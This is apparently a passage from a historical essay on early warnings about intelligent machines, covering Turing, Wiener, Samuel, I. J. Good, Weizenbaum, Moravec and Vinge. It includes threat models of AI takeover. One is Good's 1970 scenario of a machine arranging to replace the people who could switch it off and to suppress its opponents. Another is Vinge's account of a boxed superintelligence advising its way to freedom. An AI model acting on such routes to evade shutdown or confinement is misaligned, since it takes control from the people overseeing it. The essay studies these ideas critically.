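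Turing proposed no restraint. He expected "great opposition" to building intelligent machines unless people had become much more tolerant since the days of Galileo. The comparison casts the opponents as persecutors. He thought intellectuals would object because they feared losing their jobs, but that they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say. He mentioned switching off the power at strategic moments only to say that people would feel humbled even if this worked. He did not say who would control the switch or how they would recognise such a moment, and I. J. Good later objected to relying on it at all.

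### Was Turing joking?

Jack Copeland, a philosopher who edited Turing's papers, does not take these passages as a warning. In 2004 he called Turing's vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". The Oxford University Press essay likewise presents Turing as mocking people who feared computers, and treats his reference to Butler's satire as a sign that he was being ironic. It also notes that Turing called the prospect "remote", and that he said in 1952 that it would be at least a hundred years before a computer passed his test for thinking.

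Turing did joke about computers. He was plainly teasing the intellectuals when he told the press that a sonnet by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. But the essay quotes only one word of his forecast, in which he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety". He said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years, which is an outer limit and leaves room for it to come much sooner. His 1952 estimate allows a machine to pass the test in the 2050s, and he expected thinking machines to overtake people not long after that.

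The essay also treats Turing's citation of *Erewhon* as proof that his remark about the pig and the rat was a joke, but the two come from different broadcasts. In the talk where he made the remark, Turing used it to draw a serious contrast between animals, which have not been getting noticeably cleverer, and machines, which might. He seems to have enjoyed other people's alarm, but he could do that and still think that machines would one day take control.

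### Wiener refuses a request

Norbert Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts that he developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war. Afterwards, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused, and in his first public act of restraint he published the refusal in The Atlantic Monthly as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

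Wiener wrote that scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown this was not always innocent. He argued that publishing information about a weapon made it "practically certain that that weapon will be used". He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would protect nobody at home. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

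Wiener knew that his refusal would not keep the paper from the missile project. The paper belonged to a government organisation, and he told the researcher to apply there. He described his protest as *pro forma*, since anyone who tried hard enough could get hold of the paper. In *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist newspaper Labor Action, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of "limited utility", and admitted that some of Wiener's less scrupulous critics had the better logic. A refusal like this can stop a project only if nobody else can supply the same knowledge or enough others refuse too. Wiener sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves.

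The following year Wiener was more pessimistic about holding back a whole field. In a passage of *Cybernetics* (1948) reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that scientists "do not even have the choice of suppressing these new technical developments", and that anyone who tried would only leave the subject to others. This is consistent with his letter, because a scientist can refuse to help with missiles without expecting to stop a science. Even if suppression was impossible, he could still warn people about how they used the machines.

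In 1949 The New York Times asked Wiener for an article on the coming machine age. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, which counts him among the false prophets, quotes from the second draft. In it he predicted that machines would do what people asked, "and not what we ought to ask them to do". The editor rejected this draft and asked to see the first again so that he could combine the two. Wiener declined, and the article never appeared.

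### Machines faster than their makers

Wiener (1960) developed the warning into a full argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May and based on a lecture he had given the previous December. He began by attacking the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people had inferred from this that machines must always remain subject to their makers, and so had dismissed Butler's prediction. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's time had only power, while the new ones had some ability to think and communicate.

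His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts) on an IBM computer. A simple program of this kind rates each possible move on such things as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. It multiplies each rating by a fixed weight, adds the results, and makes the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games and changes the weights to those that best fit the games it won.

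A small change in the weights can alter the program's play. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) gives 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as possible weights for command, mobility and pieces. Suppose one move gains two units of command and nothing else, while another gains one unit each of command and mobility and two of pieces. With the first set of weights, the moves score 20 and 17, so the program plays the first move. With the second set, they score 18 and 21, so it plays the second. The programmer has written the rule for adjusting the weights, but he may not know which weights the program will reach or how it will then play.

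After ten to twenty hours of play, Wiener wrote, such programs could beat the people who wrote them, and so they escaped from their makers' "completely effective control". The example does not fully support this, because a programmer who loses at checkers can still switch the machine off or rewrite the program. Wiener conceded in 1964 that Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM program, was no expert and could beat it again after some practice. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says that people exaggerated the program's single win in a publicised match of 1962, until many believed that computers had solved checkers. The program does show that a machine can act in ways its maker did not foresee, which is all the next step of the argument requires.

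Wiener accepted that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built. But they might take longer to understand it than the machine took to do its work, and by then their criticism would be useless. He compared them to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake.

Wiener argued that having a way to stop a machine is not enough. People steer by feedback, watching the effects of their actions and adjusting accordingly. He compared an uninformed operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, people with a working switch "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This is a serious problem for Turing's suggestion of turning off the power at strategic moments, though Wiener did not mention Turing.

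The machine does not have to be clever for this to happen. Wiener imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The owner could have avoided bankruptcy by counting the bottles in his warehouse every week. The example supports Wiener's point about information, but it also suggests that people can often solve the problem by checking more frequently if the harm builds up slowly enough.

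Wiener drew his best-known conclusion from this. If people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they must be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". People usually describe their purposes badly, but that is tolerable if they can watch the machine and correct it in time.

### The monkey's paw

Wiener explained the danger of a badly described purpose with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple acquire a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the husband wishes for £200. A man from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed their son. The company admits no responsibility but offers them £200. They use the second wish to ask for their son back, something knocks at the door, and they use the third to send the ghost away.

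In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He did not say that his son must survive, because no sane listener would need to be told. Had he added that condition, the money might have come as compensation for his wife's death instead. A person granting a favour understands countless unstated conditions, but the paw follows only those in the wish. Jack Williamson's humanoids follow their directive in much the same way, guarding people from harm but leaving them nothing worth doing.

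Wiener thought the most likely real case was a machine that learned when to start a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, whose rules people had made up, and it might win "a nominal victory on points" in a war that its own country did not survive.

Suppose the designers of such a game award one point for every enemy city destroyed. The machine compares a truce, which scores nothing, with an attack that would destroy ten enemy cities and lose nine of its own side's. The attack scores ten, so the machine attacks. If the designers then subtract a point for every city their side loses, the attack scores one and the truce still scores nothing, so the machine attacks again. To get the truce, the designers would have to decide how many enemy cities are worth one of their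 own, although they never wanted to trade cities. They could lose nine cities before they found the error, even though the machine did not disobey them or have aims of its own.

People who worry about AI today may not owe this argument to Wiener. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, notes the paper's strong overlap with themes the site's members had discussed. The overlap came as a surprise, which suggests that at least some of them had reached the same ideas without reading him.

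### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in Science on 16 September 1960. He was well placed to do so, since he had written the program that Wiener used as his main example. He also worked for IBM, which had an interest in the answer, though his argument may still be right. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper page from that year with a headline in which IBM's experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over.

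A machine "is not a genie", Samuel wrote in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. It does not work by magic, it "does not possess a will", and apart from the occasional malfunction it puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are those its programmer specified, or others that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He evidently expected readers to reject both, though Butler's philosopher had argued for the second.

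Samuel's reply works well against one part of Wiener's 1960 paper. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to the educated Greek slave of a less intelligent Roman, who "must have dominated the actions of his master". He thought people wanted their machines, like their slaves, to be intelligent and subservient, and that they could not fully have both. But a slave's intelligence threatens his master because the slave has wishes of his own. If a machine has no wishes except those its programmer gave it, greater intelligence gives it no motive to rebel.

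Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's argument about purpose, which does not depend on the machine having a will. Wiener feared a machine that carries out what its programmer specified in advance, as Samuel's obedient machine does. In the war game, nobody wanted the attack, but it is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense because it follows from the aim of scoring points by rules that people wrote. A machine without a will can also act too fast for people to stop it in time.

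If Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in means that a machine's behaviour follows from its program and its inputs, it is true but does not help anyone predict the behaviour. If it means that the programmer has foreseen everything the machine will do, Samuel's own program is a counterexample, because it beat him.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) still maintained that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) reviewed a paper Wiener had written in about 1952 and found it level-headed. Wiener had written that machines were dangerous not because of any "independent will" but because they were "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this was still correct, but complained that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation.

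Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than Samuel realised. Wiener's 1960 argument about purposes is an account of how human stupidity can pass into a machine, although his comparison with slaves encouraged Samuel's reading. Samuel also thought computers had since done so much good that the fears were "largely unjustified". But Wiener expected the danger to grow as machines became faster and more capable, so a good record up to 1981 is weak evidence against him.

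### What Wiener changed in 1964

Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.*, which MIT Press published in the last year of his life. According to The Marginalian (2019), it won a National Book Award after his death. The golem is a clay figure that a rabbi of Prague was said to have brought to life. Wiener retold the monkey's paw at greater length and answered the objection that a machine does only what its designer built into it. He called this "true in one sense", but argued that if Samuel had foreseen all his program's habits, he should have had no trouble beating it. Wiener did not mention Samuel's article, so this may or may not be a reply to it.

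Wiener's 1960 paper explained how a machine might go wrong but not why anyone would trust it with so much. The book takes up that question. In it, Wiener described a type he called the gadget worshiper, who is impatient with human beings because they are unreliable and answer back. Such a man is delighted to find a subordinate that never objects, like the robots in *R.U.R.* He may also want to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving it to a device that seems objective. Wiener compared this to loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks, and expected whoever pressed the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

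It also suggests a form of machine domination that Samuel's argument about will cannot rule out, in which machines decide what happens to people because people prefer not to decide. In February 1964, U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener, in an interview titled *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, what would happen if machines became smarter than people. He replied that if people let this happen, it would be suicide, not assassination.

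Wiener's remedies had become more practical. In 1960 he had told people to be sure of their purposes, which is hard advice to follow. In 1964 he asked for a way to intervene, saying he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had "a handle by which I could take over control" before it hit a tree. He thought failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, were useful but not sufficient. Engineers could design a pump to empty itself instead of bursting, but they could not design a similar safeguard against a danger that nobody had recognised.

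He also wanted to divide the work between people and machines, leaving people "the things which are man's". In translation, for instance, a machine could offer several versions of each sentence for an expert to choose from. In medicine, it could pick out signs for a doctor to consider, but should not complete the diagnosis without him. He thought a medical machine with a closed and permanent policy would sooner or later cause many deaths, because nobody would be correcting it.

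These limits are built in, but unlike Asimov's laws they rely on a person, not the machine, to recognise harm at many points in the process. The arrangement loses some of the machine's speed, and it fails where speed is the reason for using a machine. An officer who must answer a missile warning, for example, may not have the minute that a translator can spend on a sentence. The arrangement also depends on people continuing to do their share of the work, which gadget worshipers would gladly give up.

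Wiener still did not want to forbid research. He thought that people stunted their own intelligence when they set fixed limits on their curiosity, and he objected only to certain motives for automation and certain uses of it. In the interview with U.S. News & World Report, he compared computing to the fruit of the tree of knowledge because people could never destroy the possibility of using computers, though they could still decide whether to use one in a particular case.

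The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, whether people should halt computer technology before it was too late. He answered that stopping it would be like trying to keep a river from the sea, though people could build dams to control the flow. He added that people can kill with knives, but nobody would ban knives for that reason. Fano and Wiener both wanted to control how people used computers without abolishing them, though Fano sounds more fatalistic. When the interviewer asked how anyone could restrain further automation, Wiener said that people had restrained advances more than once before. His only example was that a country which makes a new weapon need not use it immediately.

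## I. J. Good and the ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1998

During the Second World War the statistician Irving John Good worked under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. He later taught at Manchester, did secret work for the British government and took a research post in Virginia in 1967. Around 1959 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned by changing the strength of the connections between simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. In an interview published as *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), he said that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb led him to write his best-known paper, on a machine cleverer than any person.

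Turing had predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass people. Good gave a reason it might happen suddenly. Unlike the earlier writers who had warned about machines, he also believed that people needed such a machine to survive.

### Machines that design better machines

Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once people have a good enough machine, they can set it to work designing an even better one. An "explosion" would then follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. The outcome might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good's remedy was to limit the machines by building in a very briefly stated aim, to serve human beings. Jack Williamson had given his humanoids much the same aim in 1947, and Norbert Wiener would soon explain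 that a brief statement of purpose leaves out much of what people want.

The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to the same idea ten years earlier. In 1949 lectures quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he said that automata below a critical size can make only simpler automata. Above that size, each could make others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself", and the process could become explosive. Von Neumann was discussing complexity, whereas Good wrote about intelligence and what it might do to people. When Good gave references for the idea in the 1960s, he cited only his own writings, the earliest a 1951 book review, so the references don't show that he drew on von Neumann.

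Three years after the IBM report, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* described how people might build such a machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years came after the first humans. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a little more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The steps that took evolution longest may not be the hardest for engineers, so the comparison is weak evidence about cost.

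Good foresaw trouble from overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and from unemployment, because they would design efficient robots. He thought properly "motivated" machines could suggest political and economic remedies. He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. This would have slowed the intelligence explosion, but Good treated it as an obstacle and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead.

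In 1962 Good worried mainly that rival machines would come into conflict. He therefore thought there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this "a possible route to world government".

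Good's proposal would leave only one machine, under the control of the United Nations, but he did not explain how the United Nations would get control of it. If the two machines can merge without permission from the American and Soviet governments, they are already outside their owners' control, and nothing suggests that they would obey the United Nations. If they need permission, each government has to give up the most valuable machine it has ever owned. Good was also relying on the machines to agree with each other, which Domin in *R.U.R.* planned to prevent by making robots that would hate foreign robots.

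In 1966 a writer named Cade, whom *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, also predicted a single world authority, but he expected it to be a dictatorship. He thought that a government which restricted its machine's information would get poor advice, while one which did not would surrender control of the country to it. Yet a nation led by such a machine would soon dominate the others, so they would have to surrender to machines of their own or submit. Cade's argument is more plausible than Good's summit conference because it requires only that governments fear one another, with no need for a treaty or goodwill.

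### The argument of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the paper that made Good's reputation in this field, grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Much of it concerns how brains store meanings and recall facts. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that is far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

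Good's argument relies heavily on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If people can build the first one, and it is by definition far better than people at design, it should be able to design a machine at least as good as itself and probably a better one. This is a sound reason to expect one improvement, but a weaker reason to expect a long series, because each new machine has to improve on a better design than the last one did. Even a long series would be an explosion only if the steps came quickly.

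Good also had to explain why anyone would build a machine near the human level. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no calculation for the doubling, but the later steps of his argument require only that the machine eventually becomes better than people at designing machines.

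The speed depends on how quickly the design work gets harder, as a simple calculation, which is not Good's, shows. Suppose people take 10 years to design the first machine, and each machine works 1.5 times as fast as its designer. The second design then takes 6.7 years, the third 4.4 and the fourth 3, and the total never exceeds 30 years, however many generations there are. Now suppose that each design also takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. The extra speed and difficulty cancel out, and every generation takes 10 years.

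| Generation | Finished in year, if designs stay equally hard | Finished in year, if each design is 1.5 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 20 |
| 3 | 21.1 | 30 |
| 4 | 24.1 | 40 |
| 5 | 26.0 | 50 |
| 10 | 29.5 | 100 |

In general, if each generation works *s* times faster than the last and faces a task *d* times harder, each design takes *d/s* times as long as the one before. When *d* is smaller than *s*, all the generations together take 10 ÷ (1 − *d/s*) years. With *s* at 1.5 and *d* at 1.2, for example, the total is 50 years. When *d* is larger than *s*, each design takes longer than the one before, even though the machines keep getting better.

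The machines in both columns of the table are equally good designers at each generation, so their ability alone does not determine whether an explosion occurs, and Good overstated his case when he wrote "unquestionably". The calculation also ignores work that thinking cannot speed up. If every generation needs two years for building factories and running experiments, none can take less time than that. That would still be alarmingly fast, but people would have time to examine each generation before the next one arrived.

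In a note printed after Good's 1962 chapter, the editor had raised a form of this objection, arguing that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the point about difficulty still holds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a later writer on AI risk, begins *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph and asks how much further improvement a machine gets from the intelligence it puts into improving itself. He presents this question about growth rates as an open problem.

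Good was bolder about dates, guessing in 1962 that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was more accurate about the machine's likely form, and his description fits the leading AI systems of 2026 fairly well. He expected a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, trained partly by positive and negative reinforcement and skilled in ordinary language.

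### Why build it at all?

The 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. Good does not argue for this claim at length. He says later that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it created itself.

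Good also tried, half seriously, to estimate the monetary value of an ultraintelligent machine. An economist named Carter had estimated that J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", although "the sign is uncertain". The value might be negative, since the human race might become redundant.

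This uncertainty matters more than the size of the number. By Good's figures, spending a thousandth of a keynes on the project would be worthwhile even with one chance in a billion of success, provided that success was good. Suppose instead that losing control would be as bad as keeping control would be good. Then, however large the possible benefit, the machine is worth nothing on average if people have an even chance of keeping control, and less than nothing if their chance is worse. If losing control would be nine times as bad, they need a better than 90% chance of keeping it for the machine to be worth building.

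The claim about survival is decisive, because people who will probably perish without the machine have little to lose by taking a risk with it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat suggests that Good had the nuclear arms race, war and pollution in mind. Barrat also thinks that Good hoped machines would rescue people again because he had seen them help to win a war at Bletchley Park. Barrat is probably right about war, since Good later connected the sentence with the Cold War, but the link with Bletchley is a guess.

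Even so, the argument holds only if the danger is near, the machine can remove it, and no safer remedy, such as an arms treaty, is available. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a related case in 1988, writing that a fast-growing culture could protect itself against deadly viruses, asteroids and the death of the sun. Disasters as remote as the sun's death are a reason to build the machine eventually, but Good wrote "early", which requires a nearer danger such as nuclear war. People survived the rest of the Cold War without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his claim, though they may have been lucky.

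Good seems to have had little sympathy for bans. In the 1993 interview, he told Banks that the Pythagoreans had suppressed their discovery of irrational numbers, which no fraction can express. He called this "one of the earliest cases of a ban on new technology" and mentioned a legend that they had assassinated the man who revealed it. "I suppose they were fundamentalists," he said. He was joking about ancient mathematics, so this is weak evidence of his views on machines. But it fits his papers, which discuss how to control an ultraintelligent machine but never discuss how to do without one.

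### "Docile enough"

Good wrote in 1965 that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. He takes it to mean that Good did not expect people to work out for themselves how to control the machine.

The proviso could be useful even though it looks circular. People can trust the machine's advice about control only if it is already well behaved, which seems to be what they wanted the advice to achieve. But a machine that answers honestly now might not stay under control for ever, and it might design successors that do not answer honestly. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess, so the first machine's honest advice about its successors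 would be well worth having.

So the proviso is not strictly circular, but it does require people to recognise honest advice. In some subjects they can check the advice itself. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without being able to find it, whether or not its author is honest. Advice about how to govern a machine far cleverer than its operators is harder to check, because it may work well for years and then fail. People would be safer asking a machine only slightly better than they are, whose reasoning they could still follow, but in Good's wording the advice comes from a machine that already far surpasses them.

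The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's paragraph in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and objected that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool". The objection is fair against anyone who assumes the machine would be docile, though Good had made docility a condition.

### Good's objection to the switch

Good (1970) returned to the problem in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in a journal of environmental studies. He proposed that people start an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He said he was raising the matter mainly in the hope that they would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. He argued that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them.

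An association of this kind would cost very little and would have no power to forbid anything. It is one of the mildest proposals since Butler and one of the easiest to defend, because it makes sense even to someone who thinks the danger is unlikely.

The paper also explains why cutting off the machine's power, as Turing had suggested in 1951, would not be enough. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, Good imagined a machine that gives advice about its own operators. It recommends hiring older men, who are not worried about losing their jobs, and paying them well. Then it replaces them with robots, so that nobody is left to switch it off. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

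Wiener had pointed out in 1960 that people with a working switch might not know when to use it. Good added that the machine might influence who stood beside the switch. His machine uses force only once it has nearly won. A sensible manager might accept each of its first recommendations, which recalls how Williamson's humanoids took over a town. People could block this route with a rule that no machine may advise on its own operators. But the rule would cover only the case Good thought of, and a machine cleverer than its makers could look for other routes.

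Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", if possible, "just as we should with politicians". In 1959 he had written as though people could simply give machines the right aim, but now he wanted people to keep checking that aim and was no longer sure they could. The comparison with politicians gives limited reassurance, because people restrain politicians with elections, courts and rivals of roughly equal ability, and Good had proposed in 1962 that the machine should have no rivals.

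In another passage from 1970, Good wrote that if machines took over and people died out, the society of machines might be complex and interesting but would apparently be pointless, with nobody there to be interested in it. If machines cannot be conscious, the result would be "a zombie world". George Eliot had imagined much the same planet in 1879. Good gave that world a value of zero. He thought it better than the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he judged their value to be negative.

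The comparison leaves out any society in which most people live tolerably well. A value of zero would be a catastrophe compared with such a society, even by Good's accounting. But the passage helps to explain why he could write so calmly about human extinction and still want to build the machine.

In 1982 Good wrote that after 2,500 years philosophers were "nowhere near" solving the problems that seemed to stand in the way of an ethical machine. He suggested, only as a possibility, building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them. This has the same difficulty as his proviso of 1965, in a worse form. People who cannot agree about ethics have no proof to check, and they might reject a correct answer because it offended them or accept a bad one because it was well argued. Meanwhile the machine would already exist, with whatever aims its makers had managed to give it.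 Good was right, though, that waiting for philosophers to agree might mean waiting for ever.

Good's influence on later campaigners is documented, as is Butler's influence on Turing. Julius Lukasiewicz clearly had the 1965 paper in mind when he wrote in 1974 that human survival "may depend" on an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over and make people redundant. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm cite Good's texts of 1959, 1965 and 1970 for the idea that a self-improving AI could become too powerful to stop. They add that this could be disastrous if its goals differed from people's.

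### From "survival" to "extinction"

The best evidence that Good changed his mind is a short autobiography from 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. The organisers had asked for it, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, Barrat visited Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had lived, and asked Leslie Pendleton, Good's former assistant, about the intelligence explosion. She recalled that Good had changed his view of it, and later found Barrat a copy of the autobiography among Good's papers.

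Good wrote the passage playfully, in the third person. As Barrat quotes it, he recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, said he had written it during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

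Everything published about this change seems to go back to Barrat's copy. Barrat is careless about some details of Good's life, giving his birth year as 1915 and placing him in "Hut 18" at Bletchley, whereas Banks has 1916 and Hut 8. These slips cast little doubt on a passage that Barrat copied from a document in front of him, and Pendleton remembered the change before she found the paper. A published facsimile would be better evidence.

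Two other documents neither confirm nor contradict the change. When Good described the 1965 paper to Banks in December 1993, he talked about neural networks and tiny radio transmitters and did not mention survival. In 2005 Virginia Tech, his university, reissued the opening of the paper with "survival" still in the first sentence, but a reprint normally keeps the original wording even when the author no longer agrees with it.

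The change was smaller than Barrat's term "U-turn" suggests. Good had mentioned extermination in 1959, said in 1965 that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, and described human extinction in 1970. Barrat had grouped him with the optimists, which is understandable if one reads only the opening of the 1965 paper. By 1998 Good had come to think a bad outcome more likely, but he wrote only that he suspected it, which is weaker than Barrat's summary that the explosion "wouldn't end well".

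Good changed the word because in 1998 he thought competition between countries would prevent anyone from holding the machines back. He mentioned no new discovery about machines. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to join together and bring the world closer to a single government. His later view was close to that of Butler's philosopher and Cade, who had both argued that rivalry drives people to build machines they would be wiser not to build. Good still did not ask anyone to stop. If he was right about competition, a call to stop would have been useless unless the rival countries agreed to stop together.

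## Can the technology be given up? The dispute from 1976 to 2022

By the time I. J. Good changed his mind about the ultraintelligent machine, other writers had been arguing for years about whether people could give up such a technology and what they would lose by trying. The argument began with a more limited proposal, to keep computers out of certain kinds of work.

### Work that computers should not do

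In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in whatever a person typed and turned the sentence into a question. If someone complained about "everybody", it might ask who in particular they were thinking of. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with such a simple program.

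In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should keep some tasks for themselves, such as judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, even if computers could do them. He allowed that computers might sometimes decide correctly, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). He concluded that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

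Unlike the warnings of Turing and Good, this argument does not depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. But Weizenbaum's two statements are hard to reconcile. The word "now" suggests that a wise computer could be a judge, whereas "always and necessarily" rules it out for ever. If the objection is permanent, he has to explain what is wrong with a computer's correct decision. His best answer, from 1972, is that when a computer decides, no human is responsible for the decision and nobody has a basis for challenging it. This objection is strong against a machine that gives no reasons, but weaker against one whose reasons a person can examine and overrule.

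Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to give up some research altogether. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, summarises two of Weizenbaum's tests. One excludes any project that ought to disgust every civilised person, such as coupling an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. The other excludes projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, and Weizenbaum's example was automatic speech recognition. The second test excludes too much, because almost every successful invention has such effects. Speech recognition has made it cheaper to monitor telephone calls, as he feared, but it also gives deaf people live captions.

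He admitted that these judgements had no moral force except on himself. He was therefore asking scientists to refuse as individuals, as Norbert Wiener had done in 1947, which left others free to do the work they refused.

### Two arguments that nobody can stop

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought whole countries faced the same problem. In *Mind Children* (1988) he accepted that intelligent machines threatened human existence, because they would compete with people for the same place in the world, but he thought people had very little choice about building them. If the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would soon fall to unfriendly armies or to the economic success of its trading partners. If the whole human race stopped, a virus, asteroid or other disaster would eventually destroy it.

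The second half of this argument gives little reason to hurry. Suppose other disasters have a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year. Waiting fifty years then adds a risk of about half a percentage point. If fifty years of work could reduce the chance that the machines destroy humanity from 10% to 9%, waiting is safer.

Moravec also regarded the machines as humanity's descendants, so he thought a culture could survive even if its people did not. In his later book *Robot*, quoted at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could tax the robots and support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". Anyone who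 cares about human beings, and not only about their culture, will see human extinction as one of the dangers to avoid.

His point about rivalry is harder to answer, and Vernor Vinge made it central to his case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He cited the commandment in *Dune* as an example of such a law.

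This argument is in tension with Vinge's belief that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, since the country that built it first would then win nothing. His reasoning works better for the steps leading up to that machine. Each slightly better machine helps its owner, who may not know which step is the dangerous one. If people could identify that step in advance, they would have a good reason to stop just before it, whatever their rivals did.

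Vinge rejected two ways of making a superhuman machine safe. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining it and examining its results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the captors. Over some years, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The other method was to build in rules like Asimov's. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competition would then favour machines without them.

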